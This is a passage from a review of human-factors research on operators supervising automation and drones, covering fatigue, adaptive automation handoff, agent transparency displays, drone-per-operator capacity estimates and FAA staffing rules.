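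More work may rouse a bored controller, but it cannot replace a night's sleep. In *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, Yu and colleagues had 33 people switch between rules for a long period. Their performance declined overall, and switching rules impaired it more as time went on. Taking back a task is also a switch, so a tired controller may find it hardest just when a vigilance system requires it.

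Both systems set their weights separately for each person, an approach with some support from drone research. Wilson and Russell (2007), in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task*, trained a neural network to recognize high and low workload from operators' physiological signals while they supervised simulated drones. Aid triggered by these signals improved performance significantly. The improvement was greater when the researchers set the level of task difficulty that triggered help for each operator than when they used the group average. This makes sense because a mission that overwhelms one operator may leave another with time to spare. However, every user then needs a calibration session, and a baseline recorded when she is rested may not suit her six hours later.

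### Offering automation or imposing it

When a system detects that an operator needs help, it can offer the help or impose it. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) compared these two approaches at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory and tested whether pilots should see the reasons for each change. The 24 participants were qualified army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours.

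Each aviator did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, changing radio settings on instruction, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. Software could take over any of them and performed at about 80% to 85%, roughly as well as a novice. With voluntary handoff, a switch turned red to suggest handing a task over or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. With forced handoff, the software moved tasks back and forth and the aviator could not overrule it. Aviators saw only the switches in half the sessions, while in the rest a panel also showed the system's estimate of workload and the thresholds at which it would act. Everyone completed all four combinations of handoff type and display, for ten minutes each.

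The trigger was a workload score. The researchers had used a workload model to score each of the 192 possible combinations of task states, and the software looked up the score for the current combination. They chose this method over physiological measurement because they thought it was not yet technically feasible to turn noisy physiological signals into decisions about automation. Their judgement was more cautious than that of either air traffic control team.

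Voluntary handoff helped aviators understand what was going on. On questions they answered while the simulation was frozen, their comprehension scores averaged 0.84 out of 1 with voluntary handoff and 0.64 with forced handoff. Part of this gain may come from memory, because one of the questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people are likely to remember switches they pressed themselves. Scores on questions about the immediate state of the display were lower with voluntary handoff, at 0.56 against 0.64. Voluntary handoff made no significant overall difference to workload.

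Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoff increased trust. The aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly, so the conclusion rests on a combined statistical measure and especially on where the aviators looked. Time spent watching the fuel task while it was automated averaged 13% with voluntary handoff and 26% with forced handoff. Less watching can reflect justified trust, but it can also reflect complacency when the software performs at only about 80%.

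The findings on the panel are harder to accept, because the report's own averages don't support them. The researchers report that the panel increased workload and made aviators worse at anticipating what would happen next, and they recommend leaving it off by default. Workload ratings on the NASA-TLX were almost identical, at 61.0 with the panel and 61.4 without. The two workload measures that did differ significantly, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, were both better on average with the panel. Scores for anticipating events were also higher with it, at 0.63 against 0.29. Only comprehension was better without the panel, at 0.78 against 0.70 with it.

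The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload, and they may have misread the reversed numbers. Such a misreading would not explain the anticipation scores, which they did not reverse. Unless the averages are wrong, the experiment gives little reason to hide a system's workings from pilots.

The aviators were also well rested. They had slept more than seven and a half hours on average and rated their sleepiness at 2.6 on a nine-point scale before they began. Voluntary handoff might work less well at the end of a long duty period, because each suggestion is another request to consider and could add to approval fatigue. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* argues for automatic adaptation because people may not judge their own mental state accurately. The army's voluntary version is a compromise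 in which the software identifies the need and the pilot only has to agree, but it is unknown whether tired pilots agree at the right times.

### Why detecting a change does not justify acting on it

In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026), the lead researcher of the army experiment has since argued that a system should have to establish three things before it intervenes: that the operator's condition has changed, that something will go wrong as a result, and that a particular action would prevent it. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

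A faster heartbeat or a narrower gaze can accompany fatigue, stress, surprise or productive effort, and a loose sensor can produce a false reading. Adding sensors does not necessarily help, because one head movement can disturb several signals at once, and the matching errors can look like a real change in the operator's state.

Even when a system detects fatigue correctly, it may not need to intervene. Vogl cites a flight-simulator experiment by Hamann and Carstengerdes in which physiological signs of fatigue appeared while performance stayed fairly stable. People can compensate for tiredness, at least for a time, and interrupting them may do more harm than leaving them alone.

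Intervening changes the conditions on which a forecast of trouble is based, so even a correct forecast does not show that intervening would help. In an experiment by Lagu, Landry and Yoo that Vogl describes, triggers based on heart rate moved tasks between people and software more often than triggers based on performance, and the benefits varied from task to task. Intervening also changes the signals that the system reads next. In the 2019 experiment, a controller who received manual work would have looked more alert on the EEG, so the system would have raised automation again and restored the monotony that had made him inattentive.

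Vogl proposes a chain of six layers, each with a condition that must be met before the evidence can influence the next layer. In his invented example, a pilot flying an instrument approach by hand risks drifting sideways in the 30 seconds around the moment her instruments pick up the radio beam that marks the runway's centre line.

| Layer | What the system must establish | In the example |
|---|---|---|
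| 1. Sensing | The available signals cover what it needs to know | EEG, eye, heart, control and flight-path data are all available |
| 2. Signal quality | The signals are reliable enough to use | Head movement spoils the EEG, so the system drops it for a while |
| 3. Baseline and context | The reading is unusual for this person in this situation | Raised activity is normal during an approach |
| 4. Mental state | The evidence supports one explanation over others | It cannot separate fatigue from effort, so the system applies no label |
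| 5. Forecast | A specific harmful event is likely within a set time | Risk is low at first, then rises as her gaze narrows and her steering worsens |
| 6. Policy | A permitted action is better than doing nothing | The system postpones a minor reminder until the danger has passed |

The fourth layer is optional. If the system cannot tell whether the pilot is tired or overloaded, it may forecast the sideways drift directly from her behaviour and the flight data, provided that designers have tested this method separately. In the example, the system never determines which condition she is in. It is designed only to delay one reminder and leave the flight controls alone, because actions that take more control from the operator need stronger evidence, and a forecast of drift is not evidence that the software should take over.

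By this standard, the 2019 system skipped a step. It filtered its signals, calibrated them to the individual and classified the controller's state, but then changed his work without predicting whether he would miss a conflict. The experiment also did not test whether the change prevented missed conflicts. The 2016 system skipped the same step, although its display changes needed less justification because they were smaller and easily reversed.

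Afergan (2014) took precautions to limit the harm from wrong classifications in a simulated drone task with periods of both boredom and high workload. The system acted only when confidence in its estimate of the operator's state was high, and it changed only parts of the screen that the operator had no reason to monitor. These precautions do not show whether acting on a correct classification is useful.

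Two of Vogl's warnings apply especially to fatigue. A system that keeps updating a person's baseline may gradually include her tiredness in it, so that exhaustion counts as normal by the end of a shift. The lack of a reliable forecast is also not evidence that the operator is safe. If the system's sensors fail at four in the morning, it should report the failure or switch to a tested fallback, because silence could be mistaken for a sign that the operator is fine.

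No data support the proposal, and following it would take a lot of work, because designers would have to validate the sensors, the forecasts and the effects of every permitted action separately for each kind of work. Vogl accepts that this may not be worthwhile. He suggests testing the same sensors, models and interventions with and without the conditions between layers, and says the extra complexity is unjustified if decisions and outcomes do not improve. He also wants researchers to compare adaptive systems with fixed automation and with deliberate restraint.

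His worked example covers part of a single landing approach, but fatigue builds up over hours. The responses he lists, such as rearranging information, prompting the operator or taking over a task for a while, all assume that she stays at her post. If an operator has been awake all night, replacing her may be the action that most deserves to pass his sixth layer.

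## Displays that show the reasoning of software directing unmanned vehicles

Unlike adaptive automation, which changes who does a task, an explanatory interface leaves the task with the operator and shows what an agent proposes and why, to make the task easier. Much of the research is military and concerns operators who direct several unmanned vehicles with the help of a planning agent. The display is meant to save them from having to work out the agent's reasoning for every plan, but reading it also takes effort.

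### Three levels of information

Many of these displays follow the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues set out in a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Its three levels correspond to perceiving a situation, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
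|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | Send drone 3 to inspect the boat |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Drone 3 is the nearest one with enough fuel |
| 3 | The expected result, the chance of success and the uncertainty | Arrival in four minutes, or six if the wind picks up |

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 studies of explanatory displays, eight of which used this model. All 17 compared displays that gave less information with ones that gave more, so the operators who got the fullest explanation usually also had the most to read.

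### Judging an agent's plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested all three levels. Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer interface, and an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each level. In three of every eight, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intent.

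Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with the level of transparency. Response times did not increase, and neither did workload, as measured by participants' ratings and by objective measures. Earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but increased workload and slowed responses. Mercado and colleagues concluded that transparency can improve performance without these drawbacks.

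Transparency also seems to have made operators better at telling good plans from bad ones, not just more or less willing to accept plans. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that in base-defence experiments of this kind, it increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections.

The increase in trust is less clearly a benefit, because participants trusted the agent more when they could see its reasoning even though it made the same number of mistakes at every level. This did no harm while they were also judging the plans better, but it could later in a shift if an operator who trusts the agent more also checks it less.

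The agent's high error rate also limits how far the results apply to real supervision. Participants had good reason to read the explanations, because always taking the first-choice plan would have been wrong in more than a third of missions. An operator whose agent errs once a day has much less reason to read them.

It is unclear how much the uncertainty information at level 3 contributes. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that adding it did not increase trust any further. In a separate interface evaluation, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), usability appeared to fall when the display showed uncertainty, while performance rose. A later experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found that showing a related kind of information, the software's confidence in its own advice, did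 not make operators more accurate.

### More agents and more information

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, ran two experiments in which undergraduates, 12 in the first and 22 in the second, worked with two kinds of agent. One scored unmanned vehicles on travel time, search time and fuel use, then recommended vehicles for search missions. Students had to check its advice against late information, which sometimes changed the ranking. The other agent kept a ship on a set course. Students watched four readings and used fixed rules to choose one of five responses, from "OK" to "full takeover".

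In the first experiment, students dealt with one agent at a time or two at once, and the agents were of the same kind or different kinds. The total number of tasks stayed the same. The second experiment compared a level 1 display with a level 2 display. The table gives averages across the two kinds of agent.

| Measure | One agent at a time | Two agents at once | Level 1 display | Level 2 display |
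|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 39.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 36.4 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 25.0 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Self-rated difficulty keeping track | 12.7 | 15.9 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Accuracy | not reported | not reported | about 75% | 82% |

Supervising two agents at once was harder even though the amount of work was the same, which suggests that dividing attention is itself demanding. The level 2 display reduced workload by 5.6 points, about two-thirds of the 8.5 points that the second agent had added. This comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants. The gain in accuracy was about one more correct answer in the 16 tasks of each condition.

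The effect of mixing different kinds of agent is less certain than Xu and colleagues suggest in their abstract. Mixing raised workload by 2.7 points in the first experiment and 2.6 in the second, but only the first increase was statistically significant. In the first experiment, students supervising two agents at once also had lower situation awareness when the agents were of different kinds, but there was no significant difference in the second.

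Some of the reduction in workload probably came from the level 2 display doing arithmetic and analysis that students otherwise had to do themselves. Students saw the scoring formulas in both conditions, but only the level 2 display showed the worked calculation. For the ship, the level 1 display flagged abnormal readings, while the level 2 display also analysed them to help with the diagnosis. This help is useful, but it is closer to extra automation than to an explanation of an agent's reasons.

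Mercado and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that people judge an agent's work more accurately when they can see its reasoning. Their results differ on workload, which did not rise in the 2016 experiment and fell in the 2023 one. The extra calculation or the tasks could explain the difference. Xu and colleagues did not test level 3, so their experiment did not measure the effect of displaying predictions or uncertainty. They also did not report response times, so it is unclear whether their students took longer to decide.

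Their results on situation awareness also need some caution, because the students rated their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a study that measured awareness with the same questionnaire and with factual questions about the situation. Transparency improved the answers to the factual questions but not the self-ratings. The reviewers suggest the questionnaire may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

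### What the reviews found

The 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed had between 10 and 176 participants. Twelve studies used people without expertise in the work, mostly students or local volunteers. The reviewers grouped the results by the operator's task.

| Operator's role | Studies | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an agent's proposals | 6 | Usually more accurate; response times mixed | No change | Mixed, in the one study that measured it |
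| Supervising and stepping in when needed | 5 | Mostly better | Mostly lower | Improved or unchanged |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Mixed |

The evidence on these displays is stronger for people who judge the software's proposals than for people who only monitor, where it is weakest, even though the vigilance decrement mainly affects people who monitor. No study found that transparency made decisions less accurate, but several found no difference in accuracy.

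A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. Greater dependence helps when the software is right, but people may also rely on it when it is wrong. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites research in which transparency made people less accurate because it biased them towards agreeing with the software. In the experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, however, transparency increased participants' sensitivity, sped up their correct decisions and lowered their perceived workload.

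*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls the experimental evidence for these displays promising but incomplete, and notes that some increase cognitive demands or have inconsistent effects across tasks.

### The cost of reading explanations

Only two of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found an increase in workload, and in both it seems to have come from reading. In one, eye tracking showed that each look at the display lasted longer when it contained more information. In the other, transparency raised NASA-TLX scores, mainly because participants reported more physical demand. The researchers put this down to the extra text.

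Reading a display can also take attention away from the work. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear control room operators. In the first two, the screens showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled, along with other feedback. Operators found the task less complex and responded faster to faults. In the third, an agent started up the whole plant, and separate displays showed its activity. Workload and situation awareness did not change, but operators detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays distracted them. The third experiment also used a different type of automation, so the position of the displays may not fully explain the result.

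Whether an explanation saves effort depends on how hard the plan is to judge. Suppose an operator needs 40 seconds to judge a difficult plan without an explanation and 25 seconds with one, 15 for reading and 10 for checking. A routine plan takes her 10 seconds without an explanation and 20 seconds with one, 15 for reading and 5 for checking. If 45 of the day's 60 plans are routine, explaining every plan adds nearly four minutes to her work, while explaining only the 15 difficult plans saves her the same amount.

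These figures are invented, and seconds are only a rough measure of effort, but the example shows why an explanation that helps with hard decisions in an experiment could be a burden in a job made up mostly of easy ones. An operator who doesn't read the explanations avoids the burden but also loses the benefit. Margondai and Mouloua (2026) go further in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, proposing a theory in which the cognitive load that transparency creates depletes users' autonomy.

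### Whether explanations reduce fatigue

None of these experiments shows that explanations reduce fatigue. Mercado and colleagues measured performance, trust, workload and usability, and compared levels of transparency rather than early and late missions. Each level had only three faulty plans, so splitting the missions into halves would leave one or two per half, too few to reveal a decline. Xu and colleagues gave their questionnaires once after each condition and do not report session length. The army handoff experiment by Vogl and colleagues examined workload, situation awareness and trust rather than fatigue.

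Van de Merwe and colleagues looked for effects on situation awareness, workload and performance, but not on fatigue. Researchers in one of the studies they reviewed used the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, which includes questions about energy and tiredness, but did not report the results.

The usual design of these experiments also makes fatigue hard to detect. When every participant tries every display, researchers normally vary the order so that practice and tiredness affect all the displays equally, but this averages out changes over time. A test of fatigue would need to compare how much performance declines with each display.

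The workload results give some reason to expect that these displays reduce fatigue. If a display makes each decision less demanding, active fatigue should build up more slowly, though the display might not reduce passive fatigue. An explanation also makes the software's advice longer, and the operator may stop reading it as she tires. The students in Wohleber's study may have stopped judging the advice because they were tired.

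### What air traffic controllers want explained, and when

In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) asked eight controllers what they would need to see before letting an assistant take over some of their tasks. The controllers, all instructors with more than 15 years of experience, commented on successive designs in three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024.

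The assistant handles only routine support tasks, such as changing a transponder code, and never handles aircraft separation. In its lowest mode, it monitors and informs the controller. In the middle mode, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In the highest mode, it takes over the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto the change. It moves to a higher mode when traffic or the number of pending tasks rises, or when sensors suggest that the controller has little capacity left.

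From the workshops, the researchers derived five questions that the display should answer:

- What changed?
- Which flight or task does it affect?
- Why now?
- What happens next if I do nothing?
- What can I do about it?

The first four fit the three levels of the SAT model, with only a brief reason at level 2. The fifth concerns the controller's authority, which those levels do not cover. A short notice appears automatically when the assistant proposes or makes a change, and the controller can open a panel for more detail.

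The controllers wanted to verify changes quickly as they happened, not to receive longer or more frequent explanations. One warned, "You don't want to lose time by checking." They also asked for the assistant's information to appear on the radar screen, with a symbol next to anything the assistant had changed. The prototype used a separate interface, which Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge could divide attention and give controllers something else to monitor. The third nuclear experiment suggests this risk is real.

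Timing mattered as much as content. The prototype gave controllers five seconds to veto a change, which they considered much too short. They said ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still, and that they should be able to take back a task at any time before the assistant had started it. They also wanted five or six minutes' notice of mode changes, which affect how they plan their traffic. The highest mode is most likely to operate when controllers are busy or tired, so they may have to read the notice and decide when they have the least time to spare.

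The workshops recorded the preferences of eight controllers, who looked at the designs in a meeting rather than using them late in a night shift. They did not measure performance, workload or fatigue. Showing details only on demand may also suit alert controllers better than tired ones, who might not open the panel when they need it.

The controllers also wanted little information about their own condition. They preferred to see only the word "FATIGUE", with details available on request, because a constant readout could distract them. They suggested that the system alert a supervisor when a controller was overloaded or fatigued, so that the supervisor could reassign some of the traffic or arrange a break.

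## Limits on vehicles, shift length and rest for drone operators

An employer can decide in advance how many vehicles each operator supervises, how long a shift lasts and when operators rest, rather than wait for signs that an operator is overloaded or tired. To set these limits, the employer needs some idea of how much one person can handle.

### A simple estimate of capacity

Suppose an agent runs unattended for a time *N* and then needs the operator's attention for a time *I*. While it runs, she can attend to *N*/*I* other agents. Counting the first one, she can serve about

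*N*/*I* + 1

agents. Robotics researchers call this number "fan-out". If a drone flies for 10 minutes and then needs a 2-minute check, the answer is 10/2 + 1 = 6. She spends two minutes on each of the other five while the first one flies, and gets back to it just as it needs her again.

Each of those six drones needs 2 minutes of her attention in every 12, so together they leave her no time to rest or to think about the mission as a whole. The schedule also works only if the drones need her one after another at perfectly regular intervals. In practice, two will often need her at once, and one will have to wait.

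The table shows how much waiting this causes, calculated with a standard queueing model. The averages are still 10 and 2 minutes, but both times vary at random (following exponential distributions).

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before she attends to a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 minutes |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes |

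With six drones, the average wait is longer than the check itself. That could matter for a drone that is low on fuel, though it may not for one photographing a field. The operator is free 19% of the time, but only in short, unpredictable gaps, which are a poor substitute for a break.

Switching between drones lowers the estimate further. According to Porat and colleagues, operators who switch lose orientation and situation awareness, have a higher workload, and respond more slowly and less accurately. If the operator needs 30 seconds to remember what each drone was doing, *I* rises to 2.5 minutes and the estimate falls to five. If fatigue then slows her until each visit takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds, the estimate falls to four.

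An employer may also want the operator to keep some of her time free. Each drone takes up *I*/(*N* + *I*) of her time, so if she can spend at most a share *u* of it on drones, she can serve up to *u*(*N*/*I* + 1) of them. If *u* is 70%, the tired operator's limit falls from four drones to 2.8, so she can serve only two. The delays in this example are invented, but they show how an estimate of six drones can fall to two without anything unusual happening.

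The formula can also overstate capacity, because a tired operator may check less carefully instead of slowing down. If her checks take 30 seconds instead of two minutes, the formula gives a capacity of 21 drones, even though she has only become less careful. An employer who estimates *I* from activity logs could therefore mistake approval fatigue for skill and assign her more work. The employer could guard against this by planting errors and measuring *I* only while operators are still catching them.

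### Three drones or fifteen

The number of drones one operator can supervise depends heavily on what the operator has to do for each drone. Porat and colleagues tested five military drone operators, with four to seven years of experience, in a simulated control room. At first, each operator monitored the technical health of five drones by comparing 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist, and could see only one drone's readings at a time. Checking one drone took five minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The operators found the work exhausting in less than an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth drone.

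The researchers then displayed all the drones' readings together and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. The time to check a drone fell from five minutes to two, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. These results held when the researchers doubled the number of drones to ten. Operators were no faster at finding the source of a fault or noticing that a drone had left its route. The same five people took part each time, at least a month apart, so practice may account for some of the gain.

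Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones with moderate automation, but could control the missions and cameras of only three. A limit on drones per person therefore means little unless it specifies what the operator has to do. Once operators reached the limit of three, the researchers compared one person with a team handling the same number of drones. Teams generally did better, except when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped. One person then did better because a team had to put effort into coordination.

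Students with less experience reached a similar limit in a simulated search for wildfires. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) tested five aerospace students, who each flew a 30-minute mission in three equal phases. They started with three drones, and each later phase had more drones and a larger search area. Besides looking for fires, the students had to watch each drone's fuel, navigation and radio link.

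The students found three drones manageable and had more difficulty in the later phases, when they controlled more than six. Their average workload rating rose from 2.9 in the first phase to 5.9 in the second and 7.8 in the third, while their rating of their own situation awareness fell from 9.6 to 6.2 and then 4.0. They gave all the ratings from memory after the mission. The experiment had only three phases, so it could show that more drones were harder to manage, but not how many are too many for one operator.

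Other measurements suggest that the students were reaching their limit. They clicked the mouse more in the second phase than in the first, but not significantly more in the third, even though unfinished maintenance tasks kept increasing. This pattern would be expected if they were already working at full speed. But the increase in unfinished tasks is limited evidence of this, because more drones can have more unfinished tasks even if the operator looks after each one equally well.

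Planke and colleagues say that complexity grew exponentially with the number of drones, mainly because of interactions between drones. If interactions occur between pairs, the growth is closer to the square of the number. Going from three drones to six raises the number of pairs from 3 to 15, which multiplies the possible conflicts by five. The formula *N*/*I* + 1 omits these interactions because it treats each drone as a separate job.

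Grouping the drones was meant to reduce this complexity. A student could assign drones to a team responsible for one area, and the software then helped choose search areas, plan routes and allocate drones. Students tended to manage drones individually in the first phase and in teams later, and the researchers observed that students kept better situation awareness with teams. But the students chose for themselves whether to use teams, so those who did may have been coping better anyway or may have trusted the software more. Those who kept managing drones individually said the automation was not transparent or reliable enough.

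Students supervising drones in teams still had to deal with single drones, for example to fix a technical fault or point a sensor at a fire. They sometimes failed to step in when a drone needed them because they were busy with another task, had too much on the screen or assumed that the software would solve the problem. Grouping may therefore let a drone run unattended for longer but make it easier to miss when it needs attention.

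The experiment measured workload, not fatigue. The phase with the most drones always came last, so the effect of the extra drones cannot be separated from any tiredness that had built up by then. An EEG index of workload was much higher during a five-minute rest after the mission than during the rest before it, and about as high as in the second phase. This may be an after-effect of the mission. Planke and colleagues suspect that the students did not rest properly, but this cannot be distinguished from fatigue in the data.

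### The study for the Federal Aviation Administration

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would have to turn such findings into limits. It commissioned a study, called A26, from ASSURE, an alliance of universities that researches drone safety. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) began with a review of about 100 papers. Most described experiments with human participants, typically in simulations, with two to twenty vehicles. None was a field study of the kind of mission companies want to fly. Researchers relied heavily on participants' own ratings of workload, trust and situation awareness, and very few measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost drones.

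The ASSURE researchers then built computer models of two jobs. In the first, one supervisor in an air-conditioned room oversees up to 100 identical delivery drones, each on its own errand. The researchers wrote 38 versions of this job in which something unexpected happens and ten in which something distracts the supervisor. In the second, a supervisor in difficult terrain directs up to 11 drones of different types that work together to light controlled fires along a ridge.

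ASSURE's report lists two modelling tools that bear on operators, IMPRINT for workload and SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness) for fatigue. IMPRINT was originally made to predict how much a job demands. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) explains that a modeller gives each task a start time, a stop time and scores for the demands it makes on seeing, hearing, thinking, speaking and moving. A conversation, for instance, has a speech score of 4. The software combines the scores of tasks that overlap, and a total of 60 or more counts as overload.

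Models like these can cover far more situations than laboratory experiments can, so they are useful for deciding what to test. But they calculate fatigue from the modeller's assumptions instead of measuring it in people. If the modeller assumes that supervisors respond more slowly after too little sleep, but they actually stop checking, the model will predict late responses instead of missed faults. ASSURE had planned a simulation with human participants, which could have revealed such a mistake, but a September 2021 revision of the plan removed it and expanded the modelling.

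A26 did not give the FAA a staffing limit it could adopt. The figures of 100 and 11 drones describe the scenarios, and quoting them as safe numbers would be a mistake. The modelling showed that a single supervisor has both abilities and limits, but the researchers concluded that the FAA needed to resolve further questions before it could make substantial rules for one person supervising several drones. They also could not say which human abilities matter most, alone or in combination.

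### US rules on drones per operator, duty hours and rest

Section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations prohibits one person from operating several drones at the same time. The ASSURE report describes this rule, which A26 was meant to help revise. The limit is simple to enforce, but it does not depend on how much attention each drone needs.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, responsibility for compliance would move from individual pilots to the organizations that employ them, according to *Part 108*, a guide from the drone software company AirData. Each organization would have an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who monitor flights as they happen and intervene when necessary. One coordinator could oversee more than one aircraft.

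The proposal also addresses fatigue, at least in outline. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that organizations would have to ensure that their staff are fit for duty. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* lists a separate section, 108.330, on duty and rest. This makes fatigue partly the employer's responsibility, which is sensible because a tired coordinator may misjudge her own condition and does not usually set her own hours.

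But the rules were not final in the summer of 2026. An executive order had given the FAA until April 2, 2026, to publish them. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the agency sent the final version to the White House for review on July 10 and that its contents were not yet public. It was still under review in August, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. In January, the FAA had reopened the proposal for comment on right-of-way and the detection of other aircraft, but not on staffing or rest. Companies planning shifts around the 2025 proposal were therefore relying on provisions that could still change.

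Duty and rest rules mainly address fatigue from long hours and lost sleep. They do less to prevent the vigilance decrement, which can set in within half an hour. A coordinator could comply with any reasonable daily limit and still miss a failing drone forty minutes into her shift. Preventing that would require rules on how long she monitors without a break or a change of task, and on what she does between periods of monitoring.

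### Long, uneventful shifts

A cap on the number of drones does not help an operator who has too little to do, and it may make the problem worse. Suppose better software lets each drone fly for an hour between two-minute checks. The formula then gives a capacity of 31 drones. If the employer keeps the old limit of six, the checks take up only about 19% of the operator's time, and she spends the rest watching drones that need no attention. If the employer assigns her all 31, she is busy again, but if the shared radio network fails, all 31 could need her attention at once.

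In 2013, Cummings and colleagues published a study of boredom in people who supervised several vehicles for four hours, twice as long as the watch in Wohleber's experiment. A final burst of effort, like that of Wohleber's students, would hide less of any decline in a longer watch.

In 2012, Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested alerts that arrive at a variable rate as a possible remedy. An alert interrupts the monotony, and irregular alerts are harder to anticipate than alerts every ten minutes. Unlike a break, an alert keeps the operator at her post and gives her one more thing to respond to. It doesn't return real work to her, as adaptive automation does.

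To show that alerts reduce fatigue, researchers would have to test whether operators get worse over time at noticing problems that arise between alerts. An operator can respond promptly to every alert and ignore the drones the rest of the time. Laboratory evidence on short interruptions makes it plausible that alerts reduce fatigue, but a drone operator also has to remember what several vehicles were doing before each alert.

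### One commander and a hundred robots

The most realistic evidence on load comes from OFFSET, a US military research program that tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns. Adams and colleagues collected data at the program's last field exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One person, the swarm commander, directed the robots through a virtual-reality headset and could not see them. The task was to find and deal with tags that stood for bombs, enemy fighters, civilians and other items.

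Most of the time, the commander loaded a plan prepared in advance or chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software selected suitable robots and sent them. The robots planned their own routes and flew back when their batteries ran low, so she did not steer them. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and adjusts it. As with the drone teams in the wildfire simulation, the commander could direct many vehicles with one decision.

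Two of the system's developers served as commanders. A model trained in earlier laboratory work estimated their workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable workload estimates were in the overload range, and none were in the underload range. Adams and colleagues report the overload share as 3.19%, but their counts give 3.1%. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts and lasted at most 4 minutes and 15 seconds at a time. The researchers conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

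The number of robots seems to have mattered less than what else was happening. The table shows five shifts, with overload shares calculated from the published counts.

| Shift | Robots | Commander | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 pm | 26 simulated | First | 9.5% |
| 13 November, 2.30 pm | 74 real, 20 simulated | First | 2.2% |
| 16 November, 10 am | 91 real, 30 simulated | Second | 7.7% |
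| 17 November, noon | Up to 125 simulated; later 81 real, 30 simulated | Second | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 1.30 pm | 140 real, 50 simulated | Both; only the first measured | 0% |

The highest share of overload estimates came in a shift with 26 simulated robots, run from a hotel conference room because of rain. On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the commander tried to keep as many robots as possible moving. During that time, 16% of estimates indicated overload, compared with 5% afterwards. The longest spell of overload came the next day, when the team was struggling with a failing radio network and had restarted the system with 30 simulated robots. A staffing rule based only on the number of vehicles would have missed all three situations.

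The commanders' own accounts also support this. Both said that choosing individual robots for a task increased their workload. The first felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose, such as when a wrong choice could have launched a real drone near the safety crew. Talking to teammates outside the headset was another burden. In terms of the capacity formula, every robot needed little attention while the automation worked, but many suddenly needed a lot when it did not.

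The overload figures are approximate. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of one person supervising a single drone, but both commanders rated vision among the main contributors to their workload. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced missing readings with random values in the typical range. Stress appears to have raised the estimates of physical workload, which would raise the overall score. Using an average for visual workload left out its peaks, which could have lowered the score at the busiest moments.

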